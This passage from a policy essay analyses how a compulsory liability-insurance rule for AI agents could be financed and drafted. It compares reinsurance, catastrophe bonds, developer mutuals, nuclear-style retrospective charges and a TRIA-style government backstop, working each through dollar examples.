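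If the faulty update's $100 million in losses came evenly over a week, the developer could cut them to about $14 million by withdrawing the update after a day. But agents that make payments may do most of their damage in the first few hours, before anyone notices.

Backup models work best against outages, because software can switch to another provider when a model stops responding. If a model keeps running but pays the wrong supplier, a backup helps only if something checks the payments. Leung and colleagues add that the second provider must have the capacity to take over the work, which is hard to guarantee if thousands of businesses switch at once.

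The risk to insurers is also low partly because they limit it. Trout and colleagues say that insurers do this today by excluding upstream failures and setting policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Neither measure reduces what victims lose. A law that banned the exclusions and raised the limits would need another source of money.

### Ways to pay

Leung and colleagues found no publicly described insurance product that covers one provider's failure across many policyholders. They expect companies to rely first on contracts and backup providers, then on insurers owned by their policyholders, reinsurance pools, catastrophe bonds and finally government support. The table compares the main choices for a compulsory scheme.

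| Source of money | Who pays | When they provide it | Maximum | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved limit | Insurer, out of premiums and capital | Before the fault | The reserved amount | Good if the price reflects testing |
| Reinsurance | Reinsurers | Premiums before, claims after | The contract limit | Depends on the reinsurer's checks |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Before the fault | The bond's value | Weak |
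| Mutual | Member developers | Mostly before the fault | Its funds and reinsurance | Members can inspect one another |
| Retrospective charges | All developers | After the fault | Charge per developer × number of developers | Rivals have a reason to prevent faults |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, who may recover some of it | After the fault | The amount set by law | Weaker, unless the government charges for it |

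### A limit reserved for common-cause losses

Xu and colleagues say that faults in a shared model need their own layer of cover. A law could require each customer's policy to have an ordinary limit of $1 million and a separate limit of $100,000 for common-cause losses. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would then owe at most $100 million for a faulty update. If the update affected ten instances at each customer instead of two, losses would reach $500 million, but the insurer would still owe $100 million and each victim would receive $10,000.

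Reserving the money also prevents ordinary claims from using it up. But it doesn't make the money cheaper, since the insurer still needs $98 million of capital. The developer's incentive to test would be indirect, because customers would pay the premiums. If insurers charged more for models with poor release practices, some customers would switch to models with better practices.

### Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

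An insurer could pay the first $20 million of a common-cause loss itself and buy reinsurance for the next $80 million. A large reinsurer can offer this cover more cheaply because it also insures against hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters that rarely happen in the same year, so the same capital can back all of these risks. If covering the faulty update took only a quarter of the $98 million in dedicated capital, the total cost of cover would fall from $9.8 million a year to about $4 million.

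That advantage gets smaller as AI cover grows. A reinsurer with contracts from twenty insurers may find that all the contracts depend on the same three models. Leung and colleagues suggest that reinsurers either treat a provider's failure like a named storm, with a limit on the total payout, or exclude it and sell separate cover for it. Storms are easier to handle because everyone can agree when one arrived and how strong it was, whereas a model fault has no measure of severity comparable to wind speed.

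Catastrophe bonds bring in investors from outside the insurance industry. The investors might put $80 million into a trust and receive interest. If a defined event occurs, the trust uses some or all of the money to pay claims. Holding the money in advance removes the risk that investors will default, but it also makes the bond expensive. At 8% above the return on safe assets, the bond would cost $6.4 million a year to cover an expected loss of $1.6 million. Such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market, according to Trout and colleagues.

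The bond also needs a trigger that investors trust. A simple one would be the withdrawal of an update, but the bond would then have paid out when GPT-4o's flattering update was withdrawn, despite no large insured loss. If a developer corrected a payment fault without withdrawing the update, the bond would pay nothing and insurers would still owe the claims. A trigger based on total insured losses would follow insurers' claims more closely, though the total would take months to establish.

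Bond investors have little influence over how a developer tests its software. The bond's price might reflect their view of the risk, but Trout and colleagues doubt that investors would know enough about the developers to judge it well.

### A mutual owned by developers

Trout proposed a specialised mutual that would collect money from a few large developers and pay when one of them caused a catastrophe. It could also fund safety research that no single member would pay for, since all members would benefit from fewer claims.

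If the five-developer mutual described earlier charged twice its pure premiums, or $20 million a year, it would need five years to collect $100 million. There is a 40% chance that at least one member would ship a faulty update before then, so the mutual would need reinsurance or the right to demand extra money from its members. Even with $100 million, it couldn't pay for two faults in one year. The chance of that happening is about 0.4% if the faults are independent, and higher if one attack could work on several members' models.

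Trout and colleagues point to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by American nuclear power companies, as a model of effective self-regulation. It's a good precedent for inspections but a weaker one for paying victims, because the money for the public comes from elsewhere. NEIL provides the compulsory cover for cleaning up a company's own site, which must be at least $1.06 billion per site, according to the federal nuclear regulator's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

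Members of an AI mutual would have a reason to make each other test updates properly. But they are also competitors and might not want each other to see their unreleased models, so the mutual's own engineers could do the inspections and report only the results. The mutual would also have to decide what to do about a member that failed an inspection, because expelling it would leave the riskiest developer uninsured.

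### Charging every developer afterwards

American nuclear law collects most of the money for a major accident only after it happens. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor site has $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). With 95 reactors, that can raise up to about $15 billion. The statute, reproduced by OpenJurist, calls these payments deferred premiums.

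If a court finds that this may not be enough, each owner can owe up to another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. After that, Congress decides whether to provide more. The private insurance costs an average site only about $1.5 million a year, according to the NRC.

The scheme's one serious test was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later settled claims for economic losses. They paid about $71 million in all, roughly half of the private cover then available, so the other reactor owners did not have to contribute.

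In a version for AI, suppose there are five developers and the one at fault has a $25 million policy. Ordinary claims aside, the faulty update leaves another $75 million to pay, which all five developers split equally at $15 million each. Nobody has to set aside capital beforehand, so the scheme costs very little in normal years.

However, equal charges weaken the developer's incentive to prevent faults. Halving the chance of a faulty update would save it only $150,000 a year on a $15 million charge, compared with $200,000 if it were uninsured. Weil's proposal for shared *residual* liability could avoid this by taking the developer's own assets before charging anyone else. The developer would then pay its whole $20 million, and its four rivals would pay $13.75 million each. It would keep its $200,000 incentive, and its better testing would save the rivals a total of $550,000 a year.

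Weil sees each developer's stake in its rivals' care as one of the scheme's main benefits. But without some power over a careless rival, such as a right to independent inspections, developers would be paying for a risk they could not reduce.

Collecting the money is the other difficulty. A reactor cannot move abroad, and its owner usually has other income, but an AI start-up may have spent its cash on computing power by the time the charge is due. A $15 million charge would be trivial for Anthropic but would take most of a small developer's assets. Charges based on revenue would be fairer, and each developer could pay a yearly fee for a bond covering its share.

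### A government backstop

After insurers withdrew terrorism cover in 2001, including aviation war cover, Congress created a programme to share their future losses. Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) sets out how it would work:

1. Insurers pay claims under their policies.
2. The Treasury certifies the attack, which must have caused more than $5 million of insured losses.
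3. If insured terrorism losses for the year exceed $200 million, each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums for the covered kinds of business insurance.
4. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that.
5. The government later recovers some or all of the money through a surcharge on commercial insurance.

Total annual payouts stop at $100 billion, a figure that Weil says Congress could change for AI.

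An AI fault would not qualify under TRIA unless it was part of a terrorist attack, so AI would need its own law. A law that copied TRIA's thresholds would pay nothing after the faulty update, because the $100 million in losses is below the $200 million trigger. Suppose instead that the fault caused $500 million in losses, all covered by one insurer with $100 million in annual premiums. The insurer would pay $116 million, made up of its $20 million deductible and 20% of the other $480 million. The government would pay the remaining $384 million.

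Under TRIA's formula, the government would then have to recover 140% of its payment, or about $538 million, through a surcharge on commercial policyholders generally. For losses of this size, the backstop works like an expensive loan, and restaurants and farms that had never used an AI agent would help repay it. An AI law could put the surcharge on developers and their customers instead.

TRIA has made terrorism cover widely available, but its payment rules are untested because the Treasury has never certified an attack. Hermann, an actuary, questions whether a certification process designed for physical attacks could handle a cyber catastrophe, where it may be unclear who was responsible. A law for AI could avoid that question by basing the trigger on the cause and size of the loss rather than on anyone's motives.

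The government charges insurers no premium for this protection. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and say there is evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. They prefer the nuclear model, where the industry pays a large share before the government does. Trout notes that companies may also take less care if they expect a bailout, even without a formal guarantee. An explicit backstop with a premium and a large deductible could therefore be better than an unspoken promise to rescue a major developer.

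Such programmes are hard to end. Congress intended TRIA to last three years, to give insurers time to develop a private solution. It has renewed the programme four times, and *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that both chambers had approved another seven years. Congress has also reduced the government's share. According to GAO, the insurer deductible rose from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20% in 2020, but GAO still expected significant disruption if the programme ended. An AI backstop could include a schedule of rising deductibles from the start, so that insurers would know how much more risk they had to take on each year.

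## Combining the units in one rule

No single unit passes all three tests, but a statute can use several at once. It can charge by the action, attach the largest limit to the developer, and use agent instances only to trace losses. The drafter has nine decisions to make, and this order works well because most of them depend on earlier ones:

1. Name the duty holder.
2. Choose the rating unit.
3. Attach the limit.
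4. Define the loss event.
5. Reserve money for common-cause losses.
6. Say who may stand behind the promise to pay.
7. Require proof of cover and notice of cancellation.
8. Audit usage at the end of the year.
9. State which changes require new underwriting, meaning a fresh assessment of the risk and its price.

### Who must insure, and what the premium counts

American law has not settled whether the developer or the customer pays when an agent causes harm. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who says it is unclear whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. This uncertainty affects the choice of duty holder because an ordinary liability policy pays only what its holder legally owes. If the statute makes the developer buy insurance and a court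 then holds the customer liable, the developer's policy pays nothing. The statute should therefore assign liability along with the duty to insure, or make the insurer pay the victim regardless of who was at fault.

A rule could make a single party liable to victims and let it recover money from anyone else at fault, an arrangement Trout and colleagues call exclusive liability. Victims then know whom to claim from, and companies don't buy several policies for the same loss. But if that party is the developer, a careless customer pays only when the developer pursues it. The rule can avoid this by dividing the duty to insure by cause, so that the developer insures faults that reach many customers and each customer insures its own agents' ordinary errors. A developer that runs its own agents, even for testing, also needs to insure those agents' ordinary errors.

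Revenue is the easiest rating unit to audit, but the number of actions tracks risk more closely. The statute could require developers to report how many actions of each type a customer's agents take, and let insurers set the rates. Insurers could then charge more for making a payment than for reading a file.

### Limits and the boundary between policies

A limit should grow with the possible harm. The federal rule on underground petroleum tanks does this badly. An owner of up to 100 tanks needs annual aggregate coverage of $1 million, and an owner of more than 100 needs $2 million, according to EPA (2014). That provides $10,000 per tank for an owner of 100 tanks and $2,000 per tank for an owner of 1,000. For AI customers, a limit based on the highest permissions they have registered would rise more smoothly.

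Other parts of the tank rule are worth copying. Owners must review their cover whenever they acquire or install more tanks. The required amounts do not limit what the owner owes, and they exclude legal defence costs, according to FindLaw's *Amount and scope of required financial responsibility*. Without the exclusion, $300,000 in lawyers' fees could leave only $700,000 of a $1 million limit for victims.

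In a combined rule, the definition of a loss event also determines which policy pays. Suppose the developer's policy covers any loss event that harms people through 50 or more customers, and the customers' policies cover events involving fewer customers. A fault that causes $100,000 of losses through each of 49 customers costs the customers' insurers $4.9 million. If it causes the same loss through a 50th customer, the developer's insurer owes the whole $5 million.

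Insurers will argue about cases near that boundary, and victims should not have to wait for the result. The customer's insurer could pay first, then recover the money from the developer's insurer. Once reports reached 50 customers, the developer's insurer would have to advance the money, since the customers' insurers might not have $100 million available.

The statute could instead divide the common-cause reserve among the customers' policies, so that the total would grow as the developer gained customers. But a single reserve held by the developer puts the cost on the company that can test the update, and any customer's victims can draw on the full amount. For losses above the reserve, the legislature could add an industry pool or a government backstop.

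### Who may stand behind the promise

According to California Water Boards' *Financial Responsibility*, the federal tank rule accepts a financial test of self-insurance, a guarantee, insurance, a surety bond, a letter of credit, a trust fund, state funds and other kinds of security. Neither a trust fund nor a letter of credit provides the outside inspection that an insurer might.

The self-insurance test needs a careful definition of wealth. The tank rule in the eCFR uses tangible net worth, which excludes goodwill and patent rights. An AI developer might have a market value of $10 billion that comes mostly from its models and reputation. A serious incident could destroy much of that value just when victims needed to be paid.

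Trout suggests requiring insurers to have a high financial strength rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best. Otherwise, weak insurers could win business by charging too little. The statute would still need to accept well-rated non-admitted insurers as long as few other insurers sell AI cover.

### Proof and cancellation

Under federal trucking rules, the insurer must prove coverage by filing a special form with the regulator, and the standard certificate that brokers hand out does not count, according to the law firm Barclay Damon's *The Duty to Defend*. The form also confirms that the policy contains an endorsement called the MCS-90. According to a 2009 decision of the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, this endorsement makes the insurer pay any final negligence judgment against the trucking company, up to the required minimum, so the insurer cannot deny coverage.

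An AI rule should go further, because someone who has lost $20,000 may be unable to afford a lawsuit. It could require the insurer to pay valid claims without waiting for a judgment.

A trucking insurer cannot cancel a policy until 30 days after it notifies the regulator in writing, according to the eCFR. A longer period would protect victims better but make the cover more expensive. For AI, the notice should also go to the developer, which could stop a customer's agents on the day their cover ended.

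Cover can lapse even when a company always has a policy. The tank rule therefore treats a replacement policy as a possible gap in cover if its retroactive date (the earliest date from which it covers incidents) differs from the old policy's. Suppose a developer ships a faulty update on 28 December, changes insurers on 1 January, and receives the victims' claims in February. The old policy covers only claims made before it ended, and the new one excludes faults released before 1 January, so neither pays.

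### Usage and changes during the year

A customer that expects to take 100,000 actions pays $2,000 at the start of the year. If its agents take 400,000, it owes another $6,000 after the audit. The insurer must still pay claims in the meantime, or victims would bear the cost of the customer's bad estimate.

An annual audit is simple and works for payroll. AI use can grow much faster, so monthly counts from the developer's billing records would be safer.

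The statute can require new underwriting on a schedule, after specified changes, or both. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating technical tests frequently, for example every quarter, and auditing all of a company's controls once a year. Scheduled reviews catch gradual changes but can miss a major change made the day after a test. Weil's triggers for developers, such as releasing a model's weights, would catch that. For customers, the triggers could be switching models or giving agents higher permissions. Urgent safety fixes should go out immediately, with the insurer reviewing them afterwards.

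### The combined rule in numbers

In the running example, the developer holds a policy with a $100 million annual limit reserved for common-cause losses. Each customer holds a $1 million policy for ordinary errors and pays 2 cents an action, or $2,000 a year on average. Agent instances need no bond, but each carries an identifier that links its actions to a customer and a model version.

| Part of the rule | Duty holder | Annual cost | Paid in a normal year | Paid in a year with a faulty update |
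|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-cause cover | Developer | $9.8 million | Nothing | $100 million |
| Ordinary cover | 1,000 customers | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Identifiers, for tracing | Customers | Not priced here | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | | $11.8 million | $2 million | $102 million |

In a normal year, 100 victims each recover their full $20,000. In a year with a faulty update, another 2,000 each recover their full $50,000, instead of the roughly $12,250 that a $25 million policy for the developer would have paid.

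The total before expenses is $11.8 million, or $11,800 per customer. About two-thirds of it pays for the capital behind the developer's policy. A developer with $20 million in assets could not absorb $9.8 million a year for long, so it would have to raise its prices by nearly 10 cents per action.

That price is realistic for now. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge roughly 6% to 10% of the limit for up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover. Typical cyber policies cost 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Reinsurance could bring the developer's cost closer to $4 million and the total to about $6 million.

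If better testing halved the chance of a faulty update, the price of the cover would fall only from $9.8 million to $8.9 million. Expected losses would fall by $1 million, but the insurer would still need about $99 million of capital.

Limiting how far an update can spread saves much more. Suppose the developer gave each update to only half its customers at first, and waited long enough for any fault to appear before giving it to the rest. The largest loss would then be $50 million, and cover for that amount would cost about $4.9 million. The statute should let the required limit fall in such cases, as the FAA does when SpaceX lands a booster at sea.

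The reserve could still run out. If the developer shipped a second faulty update in the same year, the policy would have nothing left for the next 2,000 victims. The statute could prohibit new releases, except for fixes, until the developer had restored the $100 million.

### Open weights

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 customers download the model's weights and run their own copies, and these customers account for $20 million of the faulty update's losses.

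The rule could require each of these businesses to carry both its ordinary policy and $100,000 of cover reserved for common-cause losses. At the same rates, this would cost each business about $11,800 a year. The total cost would not change, but the 200 businesses would pay their insurers directly instead of paying part of it through the developer's fees.

If insurers can't check the actions a business reports against the developer's billing records, they could base its premium on its revenue or its spending on computing power, and offer a discount if it shares its logs. Banks could also ask for proof of insurance before accepting payments from an agent.

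Requiring developers to buy cover before releasing a model's weights would protect more people, including the victims of users nobody can identify. It could also stop universities and small companies from releasing weights, since many of them could not afford even a few million dollars. A legislature might limit the requirement to the most capable models.

A public fund could pay victims when nobody can trace the agent. Trout warns that funds financed by a fixed charge, such as the American oil spill fund's tax on each barrel, do not encourage care and are reasonable only alongside strict regulation. The fund should therefore be a last resort, with the right to recover its money if investigators later identify the user.

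### Agents that move money

The rating unit for payments could be dollars sent. If payments average $900 and, as before, make up a tenth of a customer's actions but cause nine-tenths of its ordinary losses, the insurer could charge 2 cents for every $100 sent and about a fifth of a cent for each other action. A customer whose agents took 100,000 actions but made no payments would then pay about $220 a year instead of $2,000.

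Spending caps would reduce the cost of common-cause cover. If all the losses from the faulty update were mistaken payments, the earlier cap of $10,000 per instance would limit them to $20 million. Cover for that amount would cost about $2 million a year, and the combined rule's total would fall from $11.8 million to about $4 million. Customers set the caps but the developer pays this premium, so the developer would have to offer lower prices to customers with low caps.

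An insurer could also apply the "rule of two" that Trout and colleagues describe. Under this rule, an agent may do no more than two of the following:

- process input from untrusted sources
- read private data
- communicate with outsiders or make important internal changes

If one agent reads suppliers' emails, looks up account details and sends payments, a false invoice could lead directly to a payment. The customer could separate the tasks or require approval for the payment.

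Bank records make these losses fairly easy to prove. Xu and colleagues suggest ordinary cover when logs clearly show what an agent did, and lower limits, with the customer bearing a share of the loss, when the logs show it only partly. Under a compulsory policy, the insurer should collect that share from the customer after paying the victim, so that weak evidence about the agent does not reduce what the victim receives.

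### Trout's two mandates

In December 2025, Trout compared two possible insurance mandates and argued for demanding much more cover from far fewer companies.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms | Many kinds, with many exclusions allowed | Specific catastrophes, which insurers may not exclude |
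| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Accepted insurers | Almost any, including pure captives | Highly rated insurers, but no pure captives |

Trout expects insurers to sell the shallow cover readily. They would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes where they could, and mostly wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest companies would insure themselves through pure captives.

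The deep cover would be much harder to buy. Trout expects ordinary insurers to stop offering it somewhere above $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual, or the government could make insurers provide the cover together through a joint underwriting association. Either institution would have so much money at stake with each developer that it would have to study how a catastrophe might happen.

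Trout gives the example of American Nuclear Insurers, a joint insurance pool for reactors. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premiums based on the results.

Trout acknowledges that a single insurer for the whole industry could reduce its claims under a negligence standard by keeping safety standards low, because courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. Strict liability would remove that incentive, because developers would owe damages even if they had followed normal practice.

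Captives add little money for victims, but companies have ordinary reasons to use them, such as potentially lower costs and direct access to reinsurers. A rule could accept a captive that passed most of its risk to independent reinsurers. If the reinsurers covered $90 million of the $100 million, they would have their own reason to inspect the developer.

With premiums at 6% to 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic, with about $131 billion on hand, could afford that, but the developer in the example could not. A legislature could therefore apply the combined rule generally and add Trout's narrow mandate for the largest developers. Trout's doubts about broad mandates would still apply to the customers' policies, which may do little for safety. The stronger reason to require them is that they compensate strangers whom a small business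 could not afford to pay.

### Can insurers make AI safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that insurers are unlikely to price most AI risks accurately or do much to reduce them. They base this on the record of cyber insurance:

- Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.
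- Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed how companies had set up their security. They mostly charged by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little.
- Insurers often did not know which safeguards worked, partly because lawyers managing an incident sometimes kept the findings out of the records.
- Many companies depended on the same software, so insurers limited their cover for fear of a catastrophe.

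Closer inspection might have helped, but insurers worried that clients would leave for a less demanding competitor. Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI, except for visible, frequent harms such as driverless car crashes. They think insurers will help AI companies avoid liability without making AI systems much safer, and prefer laws that require companies to report risks and incidents.

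Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that even crude prices restrain risky activity. If customers paid the combined rule's whole cost, each action would cost them about 12 cents more, and a customer that gained only 5 cents from an action would stop taking it. This works even if the insurer knows nothing about the customer's safeguards. But it would also discourage some harmless actions and give the customer no reason to supervise the actions it still takes.

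Trout also argues that insurers can require specific safeguards before they sell a policy, as cyber insurers now do with multi-factor authentication. They can also test an AI system by attacking it, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. Weil adds that insurers covered satellites and reactors before they had any record of losses. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage, and if they charge more when they have little evidence, a developer can save money by giving them more. That incentive weakens if a competing insurer asks fewer questions, as Schwarcz and Wolff saw in cyber insurance.

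The two sides also interpret the cyber insurance record differently. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the industry paid out only 32.4% of its cyber premiums in claims, according to Trout. This suggests that total premiums were high enough but, as Trout acknowledges, it is little evidence of whether individual companies paid the right price.

Trout and colleagues offer more direct evidence. In a survey of German businesses, cyber losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made their clients safer, or they may only have chosen clients who were already careful, in which case insurance did not reduce the total harm.

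The objection is most serious for the developer's part of the combined rule, because full cover removes the incentive to test unless the insurer can judge the testing. The rule could make the insurer pay victims in full and then collect a $10 million retention from the developer. Halving the chance of a faulty update would then save the developer $100,000 a year, even if its premium stayed the same. That is half what it would save without insurance, so the premium should also reward things the insurer can check easily. For example, release records show how many customers received an update on its first day.

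Both sides want more reporting. Trout supports California's transparency law, and CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's reporting system. Eastland reported that in October 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately but did not specify the consequences if they didn't. An insurance rule could legally require every policyholder to report incidents and also near misses, which never appear in claims data.

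### Warning signs

Trout and colleagues also want insurance regulators to collect the number of AI policies, their premiums and the share of those premiums paid out in claims. If regulators also had usage counts and individual claim sizes, they could notice several problems before a large loss exposed them. Each sign below can have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | How it might look in the example | Possible problem | What to check |
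|---|---|---|---|
| Cover falls while use rises | Actions quadruple to 400 million while customers' total limits fall from $1 billion to $800 million | Limits are out of date, or customers are leaving agents uninsured | Limits compared with permissions, and customers without policies |
| Many near-identical registrations | The developer registers 12 models built from the same weights | The developer is splitting its model to stay below a threshold | Shared weights, owners and release records |
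| Claims just below the retention | One customer has fifty losses of $9,500 under a $10,000 retention | Someone is dividing one large loss into many events | Whether the losses share an agent, a cause or a model version |
| Limits used up early in the year | Claims have used $70 million of the developer's $100 million by March | The limit is too low, or a fault is still spreading | Whether the developer has corrected the fault and can buy more cover |
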